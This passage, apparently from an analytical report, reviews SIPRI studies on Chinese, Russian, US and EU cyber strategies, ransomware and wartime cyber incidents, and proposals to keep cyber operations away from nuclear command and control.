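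Russian strategies and laws refer almost entirely to information security and information warfare. They divide both into a technical branch, which includes attacks on machines, and a psychological branch. Saalman and colleagues find that the psychological branch has grown. Some Russian writers now describe a "war against mentality", in which an enemy tries, in peacetime as well as in war, to change a society's values and goals.

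China began with similar fears, above all of protest movements organised online. Its official documents still use the term "information security", but increasingly use "cybersecurity" too. The 2019 defence white paper calls cybersecurity a severe threat to China and refers to defending the country's "cyber border". China had practical reasons for the change. Many of its computers ran Windows XP when Microsoft ended support for it, and Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed the extent of American cyber espionage. These worries about foreign hardware and software resemble American worries about China.

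The contrast in vocabulary is real, but it is limited evidence of a difference in strategy. SIPRI (2024) noted that Chinese official documents often use "cybersecurity" and "information security" interchangeably. The contrast also fits poorly with Saalman's 2017 essay, which concluded from Chinese writings on Ukraine that China was moving towards the broad Russian idea of information conflict. Both may be right, since the conclusion appears to depend on which texts one reads, and many of the documents behind the 2017 essay were about propaganda.

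The two states' actions are better evidence. *From Normative to Operational* (Song-Pehamberger 2026), a paper funded by the US European Command, describes close cooperation at the UN. Chinese and Russian diplomats often arrived with separate proposals but usually settled on a common line by the end of a week's session, and they never criticised each other in public.

China and Russia pledged in 2015 not to attack each other in cyberspace, but hackers linked to the Chinese state have since tried to steal Russian secrets about nuclear submarines and satellite communications. In a leaked planning document, Russia's security service, the FSB, calls China "the enemy". Song-Pehamberger also contrasts China's preference for stealth with Russia's growing use of sabotage, and doubts that Beijing would trust Moscow with its best tools outside an open conflict with a country such as the United States.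 This evidence supports the 2022 report's conclusion on different grounds. In a crisis, it would be a mistake to assume that one of the two countries had approved an intrusion by the other.

### A common preference for acting early

The same report found similarities that matter more for escalation.

| Actor | Usual terms in official documents | Approach to defence and attack |
|---|---|---|
| China | "Information security", with "cybersecurity" gaining ground | "Proactive defence", which anticipates attacks and may strike first |
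| Russia | "Information security", rarely "cybersecurity" | "Active defence", which disrupts an opponent's networks before full-scale fighting |
| United States | "Cybersecurity", with growing concern about disinformation | "Defend forward", which stops hostile activity at its source |
| European Union | "Cybersecurity", along with data protection | Resilience and sanctions, with no agreement on offensive operations |

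China, Russia and the United States all describe a constant contest with no clear line between peace and war, so each can regard its own intrusions as defensive. A rival that finds the code left by an intrusion will probably see it as preparation for an attack. This is the misunderstanding Buchanan described, and it is now inherent in the strategies of all three countries.

Saalman and colleagues hope that understanding these similarities better will reduce miscalculation and offer a basis for negotiation. It might, but a government that learns its rival also believes in acting first could just as easily decide to act sooner.

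They also question the usual grouping of the EU with the United States. The two regulate privacy differently, and the EU has preferred sanctions to cyber retaliation. But both have grown more concerned about information, as China and Russia are. The theft of about 21.5 million US personnel records, disclosed in 2015, and alleged Russian interference in the 2016 election made the US government pay more attention to the information foreigners could collect about Americans or spread among them.

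Little in the report visibly comes from the workshop. Six of the report's 129 notes cite the Washington discussions or interviews, and none of those six identifies a Chinese expert as the source. The other notes mostly cite published material, which readers can check, but the report does not show whether the Chinese and Russian participants accepted its description of their countries.

### Criminal tools in wartime

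Governments have found it easier to cooperate against cybercrime than to agree on rules for cyberwarfare. In *Cyber Crossover and Its Escalatory Risks for Europe* (September 2023), Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal warn that this cooperation is at risk because states and their supporters now use criminals' methods for military ends.

They examine nine incidents with alleged Chinese, Russian or US involvement and describe how companies, governments and international bodies responded. Because it was often uncertain who was responsible, they group the cases by type of malware, so the grouping doesn't depend on guesses about the culprit. But they also label each case's aim as criminal or military, which is hard to judge without knowing who the attacker was.

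The paper also uses labels loosely. It quotes a UN definition under which cyberwarfare disrupts critical infrastructure and amounts to an armed attack, but uses "cyberwarfare" for operations that only stole data.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, appears in most of the nine cases, sometimes only as a disguise for other malware. The paper begins with three cases where ransomware was the main tool.

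In September 2020, malware called DoppelPaymer disabled 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf. The attackers got in through a flaw in remote-access software. They seem to have hit the wrong target, because they addressed their ransom note to the city's Heinrich Heine University. Germany's information security office spent two weeks trying to decrypt the systems. The hospital cancelled hundreds of operations and stopped admitting new patients.

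One patient died, but investigators concluded that the attack was not necessarily to blame because she was so ill. The SIPRI paper reports this finding but later calls the case the first cyber-related death. It also states that the attack violated the Fourth Geneva Convention, although that treaty protects hospitals in armed conflict and this was a peacetime crime.

The case nevertheless influenced policy. A vice-president of the European Commission referred to it in December 2020 when presenting plans to extend EU network security rules to more sectors, including health care. The International Committee of the Red Cross used it to argue for a digital emblem that would mark medical systems as protected.

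In May 2021, DarkSide, a group that offered its ransomware to other criminals as a service, got into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest US pipeline for refined oil products. The company shut down all 8,850 kilometres for about six days to keep the malware out of the pipeline's control systems. Petrol ran short, prices rose and 17 states declared an emergency. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in cryptocurrency, and the FBI later recovered part of it. The motive was money, but the effect resembled that of a wartime attack on fuel supplies.

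Within weeks, President Biden ordered improvements to federal cybersecurity. A law signed in March 2022 required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Even a Russian-language hacking forum banned the sale of ransomware, calling it "dangerous and toxic".

In January 2022 the FSB, acting on US requests, arrested 14 alleged members of DarkSide and another group, REvil, including a suspect in the Colonial attack. Moscow and Washington could still cooperate on a criminal case a few weeks before the invasion of Ukraine.

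In March 2022, in the first days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a group calling itself Network Battalion 65 announced that it had broken into Roscosmos, the state corporation that oversees the Russian space industry. The group reportedly had links to Anonymous, an international movement of politically motivated hackers. It published what it described as data from a Roscosmos server and declared that President Putin "no longer has control over spy satellites". The group seems to have stolen documents, but the available evidence does not show that it ever controlled a satellite.

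Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, called the hackers swindlers and said all the control centres were working normally. He also said disabling any country's satellites was "a cause for war". On 1 May Russia ordered operators of critical infrastructure to set up information security departments and tightened the rules on where their security software and hardware could come from.

### How volunteers could look like a state

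Suppose an ordinary fault had cut Russia's contact with a reconnaissance satellite on the day of the group's announcement. The hackers' boast would have seemed to explain the loss. Russian officials would then have wondered how volunteers had managed something so difficult, and would naturally have suspected that a government supporting Ukraine had helped them or was using their name.

They would have had some reason to think so, and an American denial would not have carried much weight in Moscow. In February 2022 Ukraine's digital minister had called for an "IT Army" of volunteer hackers, which allegedly came to include members of Anonymous. In June the head of US Cyber Command said the United States had carried out offensive cyber operations in support of Ukraine.

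The malware would not have shown who was responsible either. According to some security researchers, about two-thirds of the group's code matched Conti, an allegedly Russian ransomware program. If the lost satellite also supported nuclear forces, the suspected state would appear to be attacking those forces as well.

Nothing like this happened. Roscosmos could check its own control centres, and an operator who finds everything working has little reason to believe such a claim. A false claim becomes dangerous when it coincides with a real fault. SIPRI's authors warn that a government could mistake such an operation for a physical attack and respond with force. In support, they say that "Russian officials" regard disabling satellites as a cause for war, but they cite only Rogozin's remark. He was the head of a space agency and was not stating nuclear policy.

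Chinese and Russian experts at the Stockholm workshop made the opposite complaint, that others blamed them wrongly and ignored attacks on Chinese and Russian infrastructure. In 2022, for example, a Chinese government centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into China's Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has purported ties to the Chinese military. They also published technical details. A Chinese participant suggested that this was the first time Beijing had backed a public accusation with forensic evidence from a private company.

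The paper's own example of misattribution is weaker. It says that early reports blamed Russians for the Düsseldorf attack and that the culprits turned out to be Ukrainian. But it cites only a September 2020 news story about the suspected Russian link, so readers cannot see where the correction came from.

### Satellites, missiles and the nuclear question

Saalman and her colleagues did not report damage to a nuclear weapon, an early-warning sensor or a nuclear command link in any of the nine incidents. The closest case was an attack on the KA-SAT satellite network, run for the US company Viasat, as Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022. The attackers probably wanted to cut off the Ukrainian military. They disabled modems across Europe, disrupted emergency services in France and interrupted the remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United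 States blamed Russia, which did not claim responsibility.

That September, a Russian diplomat told a UN meeting that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" could become a legitimate target for retaliation. The attack shows how far damage to a shared satellite network can spread, which is the concern behind entanglement, but not how a government would react if the satellite also carried nuclear orders.

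The SIPRI paper also mentions a February 2023 hack that made Russian broadcasters transmit false missile warnings. Such warnings could cause panic, but military officers do not rely on radio broadcasts to learn of an attack.

The war cases may also make such operations look more common than they are. Most of the destructive attacks in the paper date from the weeks around the invasion, and SIPRI's 2024 yearbook reports that cyber operations mattered less to the war in 2023 than in 2022. Saalman and her colleagues chose incidents in which crime and war overlapped, so their cases cannot be used to measure how often the two overlap.

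A separate study from November 2023, *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-building Measures*, deals more directly with nuclear forces. It covers incidents caused by human error and system malfunction as well as deliberate attacks. Saalman, Saveleva Dovgal and Su (2023) warn that disrupting missile or satellite systems could provoke "conventional or even nuclear retaliation". They also note that earlier incidents led states to adopt confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, that make a state's conduct easier to predict, and suggest that these could serve as models for new ones. Including accidents makes sense for this purpose, since a hotline is useful whether a satellite failed because of an attack or a malfunction.

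### Advice to the European Union

The September 2023 paper recommends that the EU say more about non-state groups in its cyber defence policy, which mentioned them only three times, and that governments be open with companies about the risks of joining in a state's cyber operations. A company that helps to defend a country's networks in war, as Microsoft did for Ukraine, may lose some of the legal protection that civilians have. The paper also recommends that lawmakers consider space and cyberspace together when drafting laws, and that governments use small coalitions against particular kinds of malware. The model for these coalitions is the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a US-led group whose 2022 summit brought together 37 countries.

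In December 2023 SIPRI published a paper that drew on the whole project, *Advancing the Role of the European Union in Promoting Global Cyber Stability*, with Su as first author. It addresses a contradiction in the EU's position. The EU as a body has not endorsed offensive cyber operations, but several member states have developed offensive cyber capabilities and carry out offensive activities, much as China, Russia and the United States do. The paper recommends that the EU keep arguing for a strategy centred on defence and resilience while working out how to deal with member states that may take part in attacks.

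This is sensible, but Brussels's preference for defence is unlikely to reassure a Russian or Chinese official who discovers an intrusion by an EU member state. Bendiek and Bund (2023), in *Shifting Paradigms in Europe's Approach to Cyber Defence*, found that EU documents called for investment in active cyber defence while the legal and political powers to use it remained ill-defined. They argued that the EU and its members should settle the rules before using such measures.

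Sanctions, the EU's preferred response, depend on agreement about whom to punish. The EU created its cyber sanctions system in 2019 and first used it in 2020, against eight people and four organisations. The system does not cover states. EuRepoC is a European research group that tracks cyber incidents. According to its review *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Russia and China increasingly rely on proxies, and governments made no joint attributions for incidents targeting the EU.

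## Proposals for reducing cyber risk, and what has become of them, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 SIPRI's German-funded work turned from what China, Russia, the United States and the EU do to one another in cyberspace to how each protects its own networks. The new subject was cyber risk reduction, which means identifying, assessing and mitigating risks in cyberspace to limit harm. *Cyber Risk Reduction* (Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal, 2024) compares the four parties' official terms and regulations. It relies almost entirely on official documents and does not study how companies or provinces apply the regulations.

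### Four sets of rules

Chinese regulators give operators clear instructions, and their guides to risk assessment include charts, lists of steps and sometimes formulas. But official documents use "data security" as loosely as "cybersecurity" and "information security", and they tend not to name the office responsible, referring for instance to "specialized security management agencies". A company may not know which office it answers to, even though it can lose its business licence for a violation.

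Saalman and colleagues also point to the Chinese phrase "cybersecurity risk prevention", which they think suggests stopping a threat at its source before a breach. That would fit the "proactive defence" they found in Chinese strategy in 2022. In a domestic regulation, though, prevention may mean little more than fixing flaws early.

Russian agencies have clearly divided roles in cybersecurity. The digital ministry assesses the general level of protection, a technical control service keeps a database of threats and publishes methods, and the FSB monitors security. The terms for cyber risk are less consistent, with the central bank writing of "information security risk", the control service of "negative implications" and the ministry of "intolerable events". The phrase "intolerable negative events" also occurs.

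US agencies assume that intruders will get in, and try to limit the damage. They ask industry to comment on drafts of their guidance. But the guidance can conflict, and the national standards institute's website lists current and defunct reports under similar names and numbers.

The EU has the fewest rules of the four and consults widely: it received more than 210 submissions on NIS 2, its main directive on network security. The directive requires an organisation to report a significant incident within 24 hours, give an initial assessment within 72 hours and file a full report within a month. Newer laws on finance and digital products add overlapping duties, and member states apply the directive differently.

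All four restrict foreign technology. Russia banned foreign software from its critical information systems from January 2025, and a Chinese directive reportedly tells state-owned companies in finance and energy to replace foreign software by 2027. Such bans make it harder to sabotage a country through its suppliers, but they can create other weaknesses. In Russia, attacks on domestic Linux-based systems rose sharply, and the country grew more dependent on Chinese technology.

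### From New York to Stockholm

SIPRI and the German foreign ministry launched the report in New York on 11 July 2024, at a side event of the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG). The OEWG was a United Nations forum, open to all member states, that negotiated on state conduct in cyberspace until 2025. Chinese, Russian, US and European experts met under the Chatham House Rule and compared their definitions and rules. SIPRI says the discussion showed where they agreed and differed, but gives no examples.

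More than 35 experts then met in Stockholm and online on 12 and 13 September, according to SIPRI (2024). Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal moderated. SIPRI's *Cyber Risk Reduction* (2024), the workshop's programme, lists 25 panel speakers, six from Chinese institutions and four from Russian ones, a better balance than the 2022 report's acknowledgements suggested. US Cyber Command sent a strategist, while the Chinese and Russian speakers came from universities, research institutes and an arms control association. Two of the Chinese speakers, Lu Chuanying and Yang Fan, had already co-written a study with Americans on cyber threats to NC3.

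In December SIPRI published the results in *Enhancing Cyber Risk Reduction and the Role of the European Union*, by the same three researchers, with Saveleva Dovgal as first author. About 40 of its 88 notes cite views from the workshop, so the participants' contributions are much easier to see than in the 2022 report. The programme names the speakers, but readers cannot tell which of them expressed which view.

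### What the participants and SIPRI proposed

Chinese experts wanted governments to discuss cyber risk in their wider strategic dialogues, along with nuclear weapons, command and control, space and AI. They also suggested compulsory security standards for suppliers. One expert proposed a legal way round the problem of attribution. It is hard to prove that a state ordered a group of hackers to attack, but it may be enough to show that the state failed to take reasonable steps against hackers on its own territory.

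Russian experts thought that Moscow and Washington could work on avoiding accidents, setting up contact points and exercising restraint. One considered attacks on nuclear facilities a concern shared by Russia, China and the United States. Another cited Ukrainian military intelligence's claim to have "paralyzed the developer of nuclear weapons" by attacking internet providers in Snezhinsk, where Russia has a nuclear weapons institute. The claim shows how a government could come to see an attack on a civilian company as an attack on its nuclear forces, even though cutting off an institute's internet access does not disable a warhead.

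A US expert made the most direct proposal on nuclear weapons, suggesting that states agree not to target NC3 through cyber operations, to spare the infrastructure that civilians need to survive, and to answer cyber aggression only with cyber, diplomatic or economic measures. The expert linked the protection of civilian infrastructure to Article 14 of the second Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but that protocol covers civil wars. Article 54 of the first protocol, the corresponding rule for wars between states, would be a better basis.

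SIPRI's own recommendations are for the EU and its members.

| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| EU institutions | Keep a shared database of how each member state has written EU cyber directives into national law |
| EU institutions | Clarify terms and responsibilities in each sector, and set technical standards, such as dividing hospital networks so that ransomware cannot spread |
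| EU institutions | Apply export controls on intrusion software consistently, and explain them to technology companies |
| Member states | Specify penalties for each industry, share a short list of reporting and supply-chain requirements, and offer tax incentives and training |
| The EU in its diplomacy | Promote a norm against destructive cyber operations on core critical infrastructure, and wider membership of the Counter Ransomware Initiative |
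| The EU as host | Give China, Russia and the United States a place to compare terms and discuss how cyber operations affect nuclear weapons and strategic stability |
| The EU with regional bodies | Work with groups such as the ASEAN Regional Forum, and offer an EU model of risk management as a starting point for talks |

The EU could host talks about the NC3 pledge proposed by the US expert, but it could not make the pledge itself because it has no nuclear forces. France is the only member state that has them.

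### Rules at home and restraint abroad

Most of SIPRI's recommendations concern what governments require of their own companies and agencies, whereas a pledge on NC3 would limit what a state's spies and soldiers do in other countries' networks. In the hypothetical standoff over the island, state A's code would still have been in state B's ground station even if the two states had had identical definitions and reporting deadlines. Better rules might have helped B find the code sooner, perhaps before the crisis, when there was time to deal with it calmly.

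Shared terms matter when governments try to write down what a pledge covers. SIPRI's October 2025 report on AI and nuclear weapons, which Saalman co-wrote, explains that in China NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the US definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. If both governments promised to stay out of "NC3", the Americans might think the promise protected early-warning satellites and the Chinese might not.

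Two earlier dialogues dealt with restraint directly. In one, the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began a joint project on cyber operations and NC3 in 2017 and published the results in English and Chinese. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, recommend that each government review the foreign-policy effects, technical side effects, chain of command and legality of its cyber operations, as well as the intelligence it would lose if they were exposed. They also suggest that senior leaders should have to authorise any operation against NC3, and that the two governments consider promising not to target the satellites most important to it.

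Their most ambitious idea is a formal commitment not to intrude into the core of the other side's NC3. The two governments could agree on a general description of that core, exchange lists of its parts, or disclose nothing in advance. Under the last option, a government that found the other's code in a core system would say so, and the intruder would withdraw at once. This would keep the layout of each network secret, but the victim would have to reveal what it could detect, and the intruder would in effect admit to the operation.

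Chinese participants generally welcomed these forms of self-restraint, while most of the Americans thought them unwise or impractical. The Americans stressed controlling hackers and allies who might interfere with NC3, which the Chinese thought unfeasible for now. Perkovich and colleagues add that Chinese officials expect trust to come before specific disputes are settled, while US officials expect concrete steps, often of self-restraint, to create trust. The American experts nevertheless resisted the most concrete act of self-restraint.

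The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began a Track 2 dialogue between American and Russian experts in Moscow in 2019 and continued it online until the end of 2021. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) contains six proposals, though taking part did not commit anyone to all of them. The United States and Russia should:

- refrain from interfering with each other's nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems, and from digital spying inside them;
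- separate nuclear from conventional command systems where possible;
- review their own nuclear systems for digital weaknesses;
- use their cyber hotline within hours of a suspicious incident, give notice of cyber exercises and share data on missile launches;
- require the same level of approval as for nuclear use before any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent;
- stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks.

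NTI would allow one possible exception to the last of these, for a cyberattack that severely damages NC3 or warning systems. Such an attack is also the most likely to lead to nuclear retaliation.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the approval rule would require the president's approval for these operations. In the hypothetical case, A's intelligence service would have had to ask whether the ground station served nuclear forces, and the decision would have rested with the leader who would face any resulting crisis. A government can adopt such a rule without trusting or inspecting any other government.

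The rule works only if planners know that a target serves nuclear forces, and entanglement makes that hard to tell. The rule also does little to reassure the victim. B could not see whether A's leader had approved the code, and if B knew of the rule, it might conclude that the intrusion was deliberate policy.

At the Stockholm workshop, Chinese and Russian experts objected to lists of forbidden targets, like the one President Biden gave President Putin in 2021, because a list suggests that anything not on it may be attacked. The American and Russian experts in NTI's dialogue had anticipated this objection, and their proposals state that restraint toward nuclear systems does not permit interference with other systems. A rival might still conclude that it does, but a list confined to NC3 is easier to justify than a long list of civilian industries, because mistakes about NC3 could lead to nuclear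 war.

### Whether unofficial talks change policy

Sceptics can point to the long US–China dialogue series on nuclear weapons that Santoro and Gromoll helped to run, which never led to the official talks it was meant to prepare. Official talks have also gone badly. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that past US–China efforts on AI safety turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or stopped because of unrelated disputes. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes trust as low on both sides.

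Proposals may fail even after presidents agree to them. In June 2000 the US and Russian presidents signed a memorandum to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data on missile launches around the clock. According to NTI, the plan stalled over taxes, legal liability and Russian objections to US missile defence. A second attempt in 2009 also failed.

China's secrecy is a further obstacle. Saalman found in 2026 that Chinese official publications on nuclear forces contain more guiding principles than operational detail, and that most information about China's NC3 comes from secondary sources. Perkovich and colleagues describe a deadlock over which country should be open first. The United States says it can do little until China admits it has offensive cyber capabilities and agrees to discuss them. China wants the United States to acknowledge that US capabilities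 are superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits it with helping to prepare an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US and Chinese governments did not follow that meeting with another, so the unofficial dialogue helped start official talks but could not sustain them.

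The other example is a "fail-safe" review of US nuclear forces, which required nothing from Russia. An NTI study group formed in 2016 recommended that countries with nuclear weapons act independently to reduce cyber risks to those weapons, and NTI then pressed for the review. Congress mandated it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. This is NTI's own account, and others may also have wanted the review, but it is the clearest case in these dialogues of a proposal becoming policy.

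Saalman's 2026 study offers a partial answer to the problem of secrecy. She argues that technical journals, the press and industry publications reveal enough about how China, India and the United States use AI in particular weapons to give talks a common starting point. Experts could compare functions such as missile guidance or reconnaissance without first asking China to explain its command structure. But much of this material concerns aircraft, drones and maintenance, and far less of it covers the networks that carry a launch order.

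Unofficial dialogue is therefore best suited to working out proposals, finding out who objects and why, and having a text ready when governments want one. Proposals that a state can carry out alone have the best chance of adoption. A mutual promise to stay out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems requires leaders on both sides to be willing to give up useful intelligence, and experts cannot make that decision for them.

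### Developments since 2024

The OEWG ended in July 2025 with a final report, adopted by consensus, in which governments agreed to set up a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the talks. The norms are still voluntary. A more practical result was the global register of contact points, a Russian initiative that the group had supported, which opened in May 2024. Officials who discover an attack can use it to find whom to call in another government. The EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have each published material on carrying out the UN norms, but interface's *How the EU Implements the UN Cyber Norms* describes uneven progress in turning commitments into practice. SIPRI had urged the EU to promote norms and work with regional bodies, though there is no evidence that its advice led to these steps.

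New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. SIPRI (2026) called this the start of "a new phase of heightened nuclear dangers". The expiry also makes NTI's proposals harder to carry out, because NTI's leaders had hoped to put cyber risks high on the agenda of renewed arms control talks, and any such talks must now begin without a treaty in force.

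SIPRI has continued to research escalation, drawing on Saalman's work. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan 2026) cites her 2023 studies with Su and Saveleva Dovgal on the Viasat attack and on missile and satellite incidents. Its main example is Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with 117 drones in June 2025, which disabled an estimated 10 to 13 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, but officials did not call for one. The attack shows that a conventional war can damage nuclear forces without leading to nuclear use.

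Wan recommends that nuclear-armed states map how a crisis could spread between cyberspace, space and conventional fighting, involve states without nuclear weapons in that work, and update their tools for managing crises. Wan thinks new limits on these capabilities are unlikely because nuclear-armed states want an advantage over their rivals, and other states want technology that makes up for their weakness.

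Saalman's own SIPRI reports since 2024 have been about AI and nuclear weapons. The October 2025 report recommends that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising and set easily achievable goals for the near term. By February 2026 she was an associate senior fellow at the institute. SIPRI has continued its contacts with China, holding a workshop in Beijing on space and strategic stability with the Chinese arms control association that had sent a speaker to Stockholm in 2024.

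AI also complicates the approval rules proposed in 2021 and 2023, which assume that people plan each operation and know its target. If AI agents carry out intrusions with little human direction, governments will have to decide in advance which systems an agent may enter. They will also have to prepare for the chance that small groups could gain skills only states once had, a possibility Liu Yangyue raised in Saalman's 2019 volume.

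The United States and China have returned to official talks on AI, announcing a dialogue on AI safety when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents held another summit in September, and SIPRI has published an essay on the progress they made there on AI, with recommendations for the follow-on dialogue.

Experts have disagreed about how much such a dialogue should cover. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised limiting it to a modest exchange of technical practices, including on cybersecurity, and avoiding anything like an arms control negotiation. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China wanted it to include cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, incident reporting and red lines for AI in nuclear command. The modest version is more likely to survive a political quarrel, but it would not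 address restraint toward NC3. Incident reporting could help if an AI agent got into a warning system by mistake. Whether officials would report espionage code found there depends on what the two governments agree to count as an incident.
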